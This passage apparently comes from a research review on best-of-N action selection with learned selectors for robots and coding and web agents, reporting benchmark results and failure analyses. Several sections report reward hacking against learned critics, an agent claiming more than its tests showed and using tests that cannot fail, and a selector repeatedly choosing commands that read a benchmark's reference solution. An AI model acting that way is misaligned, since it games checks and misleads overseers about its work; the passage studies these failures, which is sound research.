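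Other recent results are positive. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) asked a vision-language model to draw a path for the gripper at the start of each task, then chose the candidates that stayed closest to it. This raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 points on real robots. The gain levelled off beyond eight candidates. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) reports that success rose from 49.7% to 59.2% on 18 simulated tasks, with a rule that discards unusually high scores before choosing. Another critic with the same architecture, data and rule reached only 50.8%, so the rule alone does not explain the gain.

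None of these experiments shows which selector errors caused a success or a decline, because nobody knew what the errors were. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, September 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and calls the question of how far a robot policy can be optimized against a learned judge "largely undeveloped".

### A selector with planted errors

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, built a selector whose errors they controlled. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, to propose actions. They ran their tests on *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a robot must complete a task safely, for example without touching an obstacle or a person's hand. The 60 cases consist of 20 instructions, each at three levels of difficulty.

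At each choice, π0.5 generated N candidate chunks, where N was 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75. The selector predicted the next five control steps for each candidate in a copy of the simulator and scored the result. Half the score was for safety, and this half fell with each predicted violation. The other half was for progress, such as approaching, grasping or lifting the right object. The robot carried out the highest-scoring candidate for five steps and then chose again, up to 40 times per episode. Each case ran ten times, giving 600 episodes for each combination of N and selector.

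The team planted three kinds of error in the selector's copy of the simulator:

- random noise in the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction
- an arm that responds too weakly to commands
- an arm that responds too strongly to commands

The robot always acted in the correct simulator. The perfect selector was perfect only in that it applied the same scoring rule to correct predictions. Its scores covered only the next five steps, so they were not the true values of the actions, and an action that scored well could still lead to a failure later.

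The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without any violation, and the share with at least one violation:

| Selector | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noise in object positions, N = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak, N = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong, N = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
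| Average of the three faulty selectors, N = 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, choosing among 75 candidates with a faulty selector was still better than not choosing. The faulty selectors kept about half of the perfect selector's gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations.

The normal model predicts a small gain and no harm when scores are very noisy, and the result for position noise is close to that. Within a single choice, the candidates' scores varied four to five times as much under position noise as under the two errors in the arm's response, so most of the variation was probably noise. With position noise, the chosen actions had an average score of 0.190, while the perfect selector gave the same actions 0.020. The gap between these two averages was about 0.006 and 0.005 for the two errors in the arm's response. The gaps are not comparable across errors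 because the spreads of the scores differ so much.

### Cases where more candidates did worse

Khattar and colleagues also report tasks and groups of tasks in which the results got worse as N grew:

| Case and error | N | Safe completion | Violations | Episodes per N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
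| Handing over a soda can, position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Placing a frying pan, position noise | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10 |

The team says it picked these cases after seeing the results because they showed the effect, so the cases do not show how common such reversals are. Each task also had very few episodes. In the soda task, the robot succeeded five times out of ten at N = 5 and once out of ten at N = 75. If six successes fell at random into two sets of ten episodes, the split would be at least this uneven about one time in seven, and the team had 60 cases and three errors to pick from.

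The human-safety result was more robust than the result for the obstacle tasks. With 18 repetitions per case instead of ten, safe completion still fell from 77% to 64%, while the perfect selector stayed above 80%. The decline in the obstacle tasks was weaker with more repetitions, and even in the original runs, performance partly recovered at N = 75.

Not all of these cases are overoptimization in the strict sense, where the estimated value rises while the true value falls. The frying pan case comes closest. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the faulty selector's average score for the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the perfect selector's score for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never placed the pan when using the faulty selector, but always did when using the perfect one. But in the two groups where the simulated arm was too strong, the faulty selector's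 own scores also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. Each N led the robot into different states, so comparing these averages does not isolate the effect of choosing among more actions.

### Unsafe actions that the selector predicts to be safe

The selector can choose an unsafe action in two ways. In an accepted unsafe choice, it predicts the violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the penalty. Even a perfect selector can do this, and a larger penalty would make such choices less common. In a missed unsafe choice, the selector predicts no violation, but the robot commits one.

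To isolate missed choices, Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule that discards every candidate with a predicted violation and takes the remaining candidate with the most predicted progress. They ran it on saved choices from the experiment with position noise, where they had recorded all 75 candidates. Each run used only the first N candidates, with N set to 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75, so only N changed between runs. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

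This is the blind spot from the probability calculations, measured on real proposals. Such choices are still rare, since the 400 episodes contain up to 16,000 choices. Part of the increase may come from how the team counted. At N = 5, the rule predicted no candidate to be safe in 268 choices, and the team left those out. At N = 75, it always predicted at least one to be safe, so some dangerous moments were counted only when N was large.

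Under the other two errors, missed choices rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. Each N had separate runs, so the states differ, but the counts do not depend on leaving any choices out.

Filtering on predicted safety cannot remove a chosen action whose violation the predictor missed. Candidates without a predicted violation all score zero on safety, so if the ordinary rule picks one of them, it has the highest progress score in that group, and the stricter rule would pick it too. Only better predictions, or a selection rule that relies less on the top score, could change the outcome.

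### Softer selection and different weights

Khattar and colleagues tried a softer selection rule and different weights at N = 75. The softer rule draws candidate i with probability proportional to exp(β·scoreᵢ/σ), where σ is the typical spread of the candidates' scores within a choice. At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N.

| Error | Best-of-N: safe completion, violations | Soft selection: safe completion, violations |
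|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions (β = 2) | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |
| Arm too weak (β = 16) | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm too strong (β = 8) | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |

These are the better results from four values of β tested on the same cases. No single value was best for every error and both measures. With 600 episodes per result, a difference of four points has a standard error of about three, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Two of the soft results exceed the perfect selector's 49.8%. This may be chance, or it may be because a score that covers only the next five steps is a poor reason for always choosing the top candidate.

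The team also fitted new weights for safety and progress to each kind of error. On the hardest human-safety tasks with the strong arm, this removed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% to 86% between N = 30 and N = 75. Refitting did not work in general. The team fitted the weights for the weak and strong arms on three cases and tested them on the other 57. With the strong arm, safe completion rose slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the weak arm, it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. For position noise, the fit set the safety weight to zero, and both safe completion and violations rose. The new weights also changed how strongly the rule favored high scores, so the test does not separate the effect of that change from the effect of rebalancing safety and progress.

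### Selectors trained on human preferences

The errors in that experiment were artificial. Bakshi and Bose, whose worst-case bound appears above, measured the effects of errors that arise naturally when a selector learns from preference labels. Their proposer is a small control policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, not a language model.

At each step, the planner draws 256 sequences of 20 actions around the policy's plan. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, and the learned selector scores it. The planner then averages the sequences, weighted by score, and the robot carries out the first action of the average. In gentle search, the weights differ little. In hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring sequence, so hard search is close to best-of-N. The simulator's predictions were exact in the main experiments, so any gap in performance between the learned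 selector and a perfect one came from the learned selector's errors.

The tasks included making two simulated figures run, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. For the runners, the selector learned from 2,000 pairs of clips that crowd workers had compared. For the drawer and the plate, the labels came from a program that imitates a slightly unreliable person, or from the two researchers, who compared clips without knowing which was better. The table gives the average true return:

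| Task and labels | Proposer alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah runner, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper runner, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

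In every row, hard search with the learned selector did worse than the proposer alone. The largest loss, 76%, came with the human labels, where the robot did not open the drawer in any of the 20 runs. The learned selector's errors only partly explain the loss on Hopper, because even the perfect selector did worse there than the proposer alone. Its 20-step lookahead was too short to predict that the runner would fall. In a window-opening task, harder search helped with every number of labels.

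Bakshi and Bose also tested ordinary best-of-N on single actions, using noisy copies of the proposer's action as candidates. A single noisy action gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. When a selector trained on 500 synthetic pairs chose among 16 candidates, the returns fell to 530 and 375. On the plate task, choosing among just four candidates was already harmful. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every N they tried. But more training pairs did not always protect against stronger optimization. On the plate task, hard search over whole plans still reduced the return from 977 to 319 with 2,000 pairs.

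### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons misleads

Developers usually test a selector on labelled comparisons that they kept out of its training. The selectors did well on this test, agreeing with 75% to 97% of the labels. The selector that led to the worst result, which was trained on human labels for the drawer, had the highest accuracy.

The held-out pairs are much easier than the choices the selector has to make. In the drawer task, they came from recordings of the policy acting with different amounts of added noise, from none to a great deal, so one clip was often clearly better. The planner's candidates are all variations on one plan from the same state. The drawer selector with 500 labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's candidates. On Hopper, by contrast, the selector's scores for single steps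 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true rewards in the recordings, but the correlation was 0.66 for the planner's candidates.

Checking the human labels against the true ranking left out the comparisons that mattered. The labeller could not decide on 55 of the 300 drawer pairs, and on the rest the labels agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 labels with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs, and it did as well when they dropped 55 random pairs. But when they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, even in their true order, it never opened the drawer. The selector needed the missing close comparisons to learn that pulling 10 cm in front of the handle is worse than pulling the handle.

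Hard search also takes the robot to places the recordings do not cover. With synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner of its workspace that it had never visited and that the selector rated highly. Replacing half of the 500 labels with comparisons of the planner's own behaviour raised the return from 504 to 834. Wan and colleagues point out that an agreement rate applies only to the kind of behaviour it was measured on. They cite a robot judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between real and model-generated videos of the same tasks.

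Monitoring the selector's scores during operation is not a reliable way to detect failure either. On the drawer with synthetic labels, its estimate for the whole episode rose as the true return fell. On the plate task and with human labels, both fell. Bakshi and Bose think the planner kept finding plans that looked good and abandoning them for others at the next step, so the robot never achieved the result predicted for any of them.

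A better test is to have someone rank pairs of the planner's own candidates. Bakshi and Bose used 100 such pairs to decide how much weight the planner should give the scores. When the ranking was exact, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the proposer's return, which is safe but no improvement over the proposer. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the test pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only five of ten runs, because the test could not reveal mistakes that the person and the selector shared.

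### Rewarding the right action on the wrong object

A selector can also have high overall accuracy because most failures are easy to recognise. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied this with Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. They trained a robot policy to get higher scores on the task of opening the middle one of several drawers, rather than choosing among sampled actions. Training a policy this way also optimizes against the same errors.

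Training the policy on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The effect carried over to a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion.

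Before training, Robometer scored a success above a failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures achieved very little and got low scores.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by applying soft selection's exponential weights to whole episodes. When the preference for high scores is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all episodes 0.32, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced the low-scoring failures. When the preference is strong, the outcome with the highest individual scores displaces the others. The team also saw this in a version where the policy stayed fixed and training changed only which of 24 random inputs it received. One training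 method concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs, and wrong-drawer failures increased while success fell.

This explanation lets a developer check for problems before any optimization. The developer runs the unmodified proposer, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of each kind of failure with that of the outcomes it could replace. In a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, the team used this check to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more failures. Stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of episodes in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The check needs only 120 to 512 episodes, but it misses any kind of failure the developer hasn't thought to label.

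## Trials with agents in terminals and software repositories

A coding agent usually works in an environment that nobody can rewind, so researchers cannot also carry out the rejected commands to see whether one of them was better. They can only measure how often the agent completes its tasks with a selector and without one. Several teams have run such trials, and the selectors in three of them learned to judge commands in quite different ways:

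| Trial | Proposer | Selector | Basis of its judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zainullina and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, or GPT-4o | Critic with 70 billion parameters | Results of 80,000 attempts at software issues |
| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | TMAX-9B itself | General ability |
| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | Fine-tuned copy of TMAX-9B | 117,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Kang and colleagues | TMAX-9B | GPT-5.6 Sol | General ability |
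| Bhandari and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B, or K2-Horizon-375B | Kimi-K3, or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General ability |

Only the critic is a learned value estimate in the strict sense, because it learned from task outcomes, as the selector in Best-of-Q did. The fine-tuned copy of TMAX-9B is a preference model, and the rest are general models prompted to choose.

### A critic trained on finished attempts

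Zainullina and colleagues tested their critic on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the issue, and hidden tests check whether its changes solve the issue. The team drew 50 issues at random so that it would be practical to repeat each experiment ten times. On every turn, the critic scored four commands sampled at a temperature of 0.9 (a higher temperature makes a model's samples more varied). If a run ended before the agent submitted its work, for example because the context window was full, the program started over, up to ten times.

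| Selection | Fine-tuned Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% ± 1.1 | 22.0% ± 1.5 |
| Each action, from four candidates | 32.4% ± 0.9 | 29.2% ± 1.6 |
| One of five finished attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| One of ten finished attempts | 37.6% | not tested |
| Each action, then one of five attempts | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Each action, then one of ten attempts | 44.1% | not tested |

The ± figures are standard errors over the ten repetitions. For the Qwen agent, action selection gained 9.6 points, about seven times the standard error of that difference, so random variation between repetitions cannot explain the gain. But all ten repetitions used the same 50 issues, and a different 50 could shift either success rate by several points, though the difference between them would shift less. The team also used these issues to choose the temperature, the number of candidates and the critic's training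 settings, which probably makes the scores slightly too high. On all 500 issues, the agent reached 40.8% with eight candidates per turn and 15 attempts, which is lower than the 44.1% above even though it used more computation.

In the GPT-4o column, action selection added seven points, about three standard errors, even though the critic was built on a weaker model than GPT-4o and trained without any GPT-4o attempts. A selector therefore does not have to be stronger than the proposer to be useful.

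Action selection also raised the share of issues that the Qwen agent solved at least once in 15 attempts, from 54% to 62%. Yu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where a step-by-step search for 32 solutions solved fewer problems at least once than 32 independent attempts did. The agent's attempts may have stayed varied enough to avoid this because action selection never dropped one attempt in favor of another, as that search did with partial solutions.

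The best value of λ for training the critic was 0.7, where 1 would mean training on final results alone. The discount factor γ had to be close to 1, because with a lower γ the agent tended to skip steps such as reproducing the issue or running tests. The critic's base model also made a large difference. Without the restarts, the Qwen agent solved 16.2% of issues with no critic, about 20% to 21% with critics of seven or eight billion parameters, 22.8% with one built on Qwen2.5-72B and 26.8% with one built on Llama 3.1-70B. The team tuned the training settings only for the Llama 3.1-70B critic, so the comparison between the two large critics is not quite fair. Critics trained on only part of the data tended to do worse.

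Success rose with the number of candidates at every temperature and levelled off at eight. A high temperature helped when there were few candidates because it made them more varied, but temperature hardly mattered when there were many, unless it was very low. Zainullina and colleagues attribute the plateau to the critic, which could not distinguish between candidates well enough for more than eight to help.

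They also observed that failed runs received higher value estimates with action selection than without it, which they call value hacking. Any noisy selector would produce some of this effect, since the highest of four estimates tends to be too high. The effect is not overoptimization in the strict sense, because success was rising at the same time. They suggest retraining the critic on the failed runs that resulted from its selections.

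### The same benchmark in 2026

These success rates are now far out of date. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer models, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve 75.5% and 72.6% of the full benchmark in a single attempt without a selector. The 2025 agents had many more failures for a selector to prevent, so newer models may not gain as much from one.

With the newer models, selecting on every turn barely changed the share of issues solved. When each model chose among three of its own candidates, MiniMax went from 75.5% to 75.3% and DeepSeek from 72.6% to 72.7%, while the cost of a run rose to 3.4 and 4.0 times the original. With an untrained four-billion-parameter selector, they solved 76.4% and 72.5%. Both models were capable of solving more, since with three full attempts they solved 82.2% and 80.6% of the issues at least once.

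Zou and colleagues also trained the small selector on scores from GPT-5.6. They tested one version on 202 issues whose outcomes varied a lot between runs. MiniMax's success rate was 67.2% with the selector used on every turn and 68.5% without a selector, a difference well within the margin of error. The selector did best, at 72.3%, when it intervened on fewer than one turn in 200. The team suspects that training did not prepare it for the choices it faced. Its training examples mixed commands from weak and strong models and left out near-duplicates, but at run time all the candidates come from one model and may differ only subtly. Bakshi and Bose measured the same kind of mismatch in their robot selectors.

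The best version samples alternatives only when it gives the proposer's first command a low score, which happened on fewer than 4% of turns. On the full benchmark, it scored 77.2% with MiniMax and 74.3% with DeepSeek, a gain of 1.7 points with each. Costs rose by 9% and 13%, respectively, excluding the cost of running the small selector. The gains are small given the reported error ranges of about one point on each score.

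In one variant, the team told MiniMax that a selector would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. This clearly did harm, lowering the success rate from 75.5% to 70.2% with three candidates and 69.2% with five. Guarantees that compare selection with a random pick from the candidates do not rule out such a drop.

### One proposer with different selectors

When selection improves results only a little, the cause may be weak candidates or a weak selector. Kang and colleagues separated these causes by keeping the proposer fixed. Their proposer, TMAX-9B, is a nine-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. It attempted 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite three times each, including tasks in software engineering, data processing, security and scientific computing. The selector received the task, the history and the candidates, but not the proposer's reasoning.

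The team compared three ways of asking a model to judge candidates: listwise (all in one prompt), pointwise (each scored separately) and pairwise (two at a time).

| Selector | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, listwise | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, pointwise | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, pairwise | 55.4% | 57.1% |
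| GPT-5.6 Sol, listwise | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Without a selector, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of its runs. Sampling eight commands and running the first one with valid syntax gave 49.7%, so discarding malformed commands explains none of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol and TMAX-9B both chose from lists of eight commands written by the same proposer, but the agent's success rate was 17 points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol. The candidates were evidently good enough to support a much higher success rate than the agent reached with TMAX-9B. Doubling the number of candidates changed the success rate by less than four points with any selector.

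The sampling error is too large to rank the cheaper methods with confidence. Kang and colleagues resampled the tasks to obtain 95% intervals for the gain over no selector. With eight candidates, the interval is −0.7 to 10.2 points for untrained pairwise selection and 1.4 to 12.9 points for the trained selector. They give no interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its gain of 18 points is about three times the half-width of these intervals. The listwise, pointwise and pairwise results differ by at most five points, which could be due to chance.

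Results from other settings support the smaller gains. When the proposer itself chose among its candidates by comparing them in pairs, without being trained to do so, success rose in six further combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in a seventh. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, went from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These gains seem to conflict with the failure of self-selection in Zou and colleagues' trial, but the benchmark may matter as much as the method, since Kang and colleagues also found a gain of only 1.3 points on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The two teams also used different numbers of candidates.

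### The price of more careful judging

Over a whole run, pairwise selection generates about 126,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for pointwise and 600 for listwise selection. For eight candidates, the program arranges them in a ring, compares neighbours, and then compares the four best with all the others. This takes 22 to 25 comparisons, rather than the 28 needed to compare every pair. Pairwise selection also makes each turn slower, because the two rounds of comparisons have to run one after the other.

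Much of this output may be unnecessary. When the selector answered with a single letter instead of an explanation, the whole agent used 21% fewer tokens with the untrained selector and 24% fewer with the trained one, and success rose slightly, to 56.1% and 59.2% respectively. With proposers of 4 and 27 billion parameters, the short answers reduced token use even more, but success fell by one to three percentage points.

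The same computation can instead be used to run additional complete attempts and choose among them. Kang and colleagues had TMAX-9B choose among finished attempts and estimated the cost from market prices for tokens. Choosing one of five attempts gave 57.1%, the same as the trained action selector, which cost about a third as much. Choosing one of seven gave 59.2%. Combining the trained action selector with a choice among three attempts gave 66.3% and cost less than choosing among seven.

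A weak model may be no better at judging finished attempts than at judging commands. When the four-billion-parameter version of the proposer chose among three of its own attempts, its success rate fell from 38.8% to 34.7%.

### Errors that training did not remove

Training TMAX-9B on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons made the two models agree more often. On 21 tasks kept out of training, they ranked the same candidate first in 39% of states before training and 58% after. Agreement after training was 68% in the first four turns but only 54% in turns 17 to 32, when the selector has a longer history to consider.

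Kang and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to review the disagreements and identify clear mistakes by the smaller selector. Training reduced the number of these mistakes from 3,328 to 1,810. Two thirds of the remaining mistakes were about what a command does or whether it can run in the current environment. These counts rely on GPT-5.6 Terra's judgments, since nobody ran the rejected commands.

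In one example, the trained selector misunderstood a command. The agent needed a C program to generate lowercase letters, and one candidate computed each letter as `'a' + s1`. The selector marked this as an error to be corrected to `s1 + 'a'`, which is the same sum, and chose a less promising search instead.

The other kind of error occurred when the agent had to start a server on port 9090. One candidate was a script that stopped every process whose command line contained "9090" or "main.go", then started the server. The script's own command line contained both strings, so it could stop itself before starting the server. The trained selector scored this script 7 out of 10 and the safer alternative 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored them 2 and 9.

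A selector's instructions can also mislead it. In a run with the 27-billion-parameter proposer, the task gave a rule for choosing names and a worked example that contradicted it. Two of the candidate commands were checks on the contradiction. The selector instead chose a rewrite based on a guess, because its prompt favours commands that change something over commands that only gather information. The guess was wrong, and the program passed 11 of 12 tests.

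Asking the same model again does not reliably fix such errors. When the trained selector gave five answers for each pair instead of one, it wrote five times as much text, and success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. That drop may be due to chance, but more answers will not help if the model misreads a command every time.

### Stronger selectors and the step from four to eight

Bhandari and colleagues (November 2026) used selectors that were better at the tasks than the proposers. They ran 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times with each combination of models, and the selector always chose from a list. With two candidates, results were about the same as with no selector. The table averages the results for the two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

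| | K2-Horizon, no selector | N = 4 | N = 8 | Qwen3.6, no selector | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| Submitted wrong work | 20.2% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 44.9% | 38.5% | 34.6% |
| Ran out of context | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Average turns | 70 | 41 | 35 | 65 | 40 | 34 |
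| Output tokens, relative to no selector | 1 | 3.6–3.9 | 5.6–6.3 | 1 | 5.2–5.7 | 8.2–8.7 |

Going from four to eight candidates lowered K2-Horizon's pass rate by 1.2 points and raised Qwen3.6's by 2.4. Neither change is clear evidence of a trend. Repeating the experiment on the same tasks could shift the K2-Horizon difference by about two points by chance. More runs also hit the eight-hour limit with eight candidates, because sampling and choosing among more candidates takes longer. This increase is nearly as large as the decline in K2-Horizon's pass rate.

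Qwen3.6 gained from having eight candidates instead of four only when Kimi-K3 was the selector. It passed 189 of 356 attempts with four candidates and 207 with eight under Kimi-K3, compared with 187 and 186 under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The difference of 18 attempts is not much more than chance could produce, though it would also fit if only Kimi-K3 could use the longer list.

The number of turns fell by about 40% with four candidates and about 50% with eight. The selectors favored commands that edited files or ran tests over read-only commands. They also favored longer commands that combined several steps.

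The team had a language model check 360 whole runs on 36 hard tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. With selection, the share of runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed action fell from 24% to 8–10% for K2-Horizon and from 42% to about 25% for Qwen3.6. Retrying without looking into the cause of a failure also became much rarer.

The improvement for K2-Horizon is probably somewhat overstated. The team chose the 36 tasks because K2-Horizon had failed each of them at least once without a selector, and some of those failures were bad luck that new runs would avoid even without a selector. The team did not use Qwen3.6's runs to choose the tasks, yet Qwen3.6's looping fell just as much. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the two selectors, so it may share that selector's biases.

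Selection did not improve some of K2-Horizon's behaviour. The model claimed more than its tests had established in about 30% of the judged runs with selection, compared with 28% without. It also relied on tests that could not fail, and ignored checks that contradicted a successful test, at least as often as before. This fits the outcomes of its runs, since selection prevented many from stalling but K2-Horizon submitted wrong work just as often. Qwen3.6 tested its work better with selection and submitted fewer wrong solutions.

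In one failed attempt, a strong selector, Kimi-K3, missed a requirement. Qwen3.6 had to merge user data and write a report that labelled the sources `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Six of the eight candidates used those labels, but only one of the six would also have run its script immediately, and that script contained an error. Kimi-K3 picked a candidate that ran its script but labelled the sources `a`, `b` and `c`. After that script crashed too, the agent repaired it, checked the report against the same wrong labels, and submitted it with Kimi-K3's approval. Without a selector, Qwen3.6 had passed this task all four times.

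Selecting actions for estimated progress might also favor cheating. Bhandari and colleagues had an agent inspect every passing attempt for shortcuts, such as copying a published solution. The agent flagged 13 of 1,870 passing attempts with selection and 4 of 430 without, so cheating does not explain the higher pass rates. On one task, though, the selector repeatedly picked commands that downloaded the benchmark's repository and read the reference solution.

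The extra output tokens come mostly from the proposer, which writes every candidate in full. For K2-Horizon with Kimi-K3, the proposer's output rose from 72,000 tokens per attempt to 196,000 with four candidates and 334,000 with eight, while the selector wrote under 70,000 in both cases. Shorter runs kept the proposer's output with eight candidates per turn below five times its original level. Bhandari and colleagues call the method currently too expensive for practical use and suggest applying it on only a few turns, as Zou and colleagues had tried.

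### How far the results reach

The largest gains came from selectors that were better agents than the model proposing the commands. Kimi-K3 solves about 88% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 as an agent, but K2-Horizon with Kimi-K3 as its selector passed only 77% to 78%. Someone with access to Kimi-K3 would therefore usually do better to let it write the commands. A strong selector may also be generating its own next step and picking the closest candidate, rather than estimating the value of each command. The 2025 critic is the best evidence here for learned value estimates, but it was tested with proposers that current models far surpass.

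The trials sampled at most about eight candidates per turn, too few to show the decline that experiments on written answers found with hundreds or thousands of samples. Within that range, success mostly rose or levelled off. An agent that chooses among eight candidates on each of 35 turns samples 280 commands per run. If 1% of these were ruinous and the selector always chose them, 94% of runs would fail. K2-Horizon passed 77% of its runs with eight candidates, so on most tasks such commands must be much rarer, or the agent must usually be able to repair the damage.

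A success rate also doesn't measure how often a selector picked the best available candidate. Bhandari and colleagues prove that selection helps if the chosen commands have a positive average advantage in the states the agent visits, but none of the trials measured an advantage.

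## Which choices go wrong, and how errors build up over a run

An agent's success rate does not show which of its choices were wrong or how much each mistake affected the outcome. Two teams have looked at individual choices. Biré and colleagues checked whether a web agent's candidates included a good action and whether the selector took it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, used a text game that a program can copy at any moment, so they could also play out the rejected candidates.

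### A selector for web agents

WebVoyager is a benchmark of tasks on live websites, such as finding a recipe or a flight. Biré and colleagues used 590 tasks on 15 sites. On each turn, the proposer saw a screenshot of the page and wrote three candidate actions, and their small Q-network picked one. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with errors of about one percentage point:

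| Proposer | Single action, no selector | Random pick from three | Selector's pick from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

The gain for the smallest model is large. Holo1-7B, a web agent fine-tuned from the same model on many more successful examples, solved only slightly more of the tasks (59.2%).

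The selector scored 15 to 18 points higher than a random pick from the list with every proposer, so its benefit did not come only from having alternatives. With the two stronger proposers, a random pick was 10 to 11 points worse than the action the same model writes when asked for only one. The prompt asked for a list of diverse actions, and the model usually put its preferred action first, so a random pick often replaced a good action with a weaker one. The selector had to make up for this loss before it could improve on the single action.

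This control may be too weak, however. Biré and colleagues describe it in one place as drawing from all three candidates and in another as drawing only from the second and third. If it never took the first candidate, it would do worse than a truly random pick. They did not report results for an agent that always ran the first candidate, which would be a useful comparison.

Longer lists of candidates did not raise the success rate. With a selector trained on lists of three, success was 55.7% with three candidates, 53.9% with five and 54.5% with eight. With a selector trained on lists of five, it was 53.1%, 53.4% and 52.1%. These differences are too small to show a decline. Successful runs became longer, from 9.7 steps with three candidates to 13.4 with eight for the first selector. Biré and colleagues report that long lists often contained filler, such as refreshing the page. When only two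 or three actions make sense, a model that has to write eight different ones will add poor ones, which does not happen with eight independent draws.

The selector learned from attempts on the benchmark's own websites, so the main results do not show how well it would work on a new site. A smaller test measured this on the 39 Google Flights tasks. The smallest model solved 26% of them without a selector, 48% with one trained on that site, and 43% with one trained only on three other travel sites. Most of the gain seems to carry over to the new site, though each figure has an error of about six points.

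### What went wrong in one flight search

To find out why the agent still failed, Biré and colleagues examined one task, which was to find a flight from Chicago to London on 20 December with a return on 23 December. The agent with the smallest model always failed this task, while an agent with GPT-4.1 always succeeded. They used one successful GPT-4.1 run as the reference and had GPT-4.1 check whether the smallest model's candidate actions included the reference action.

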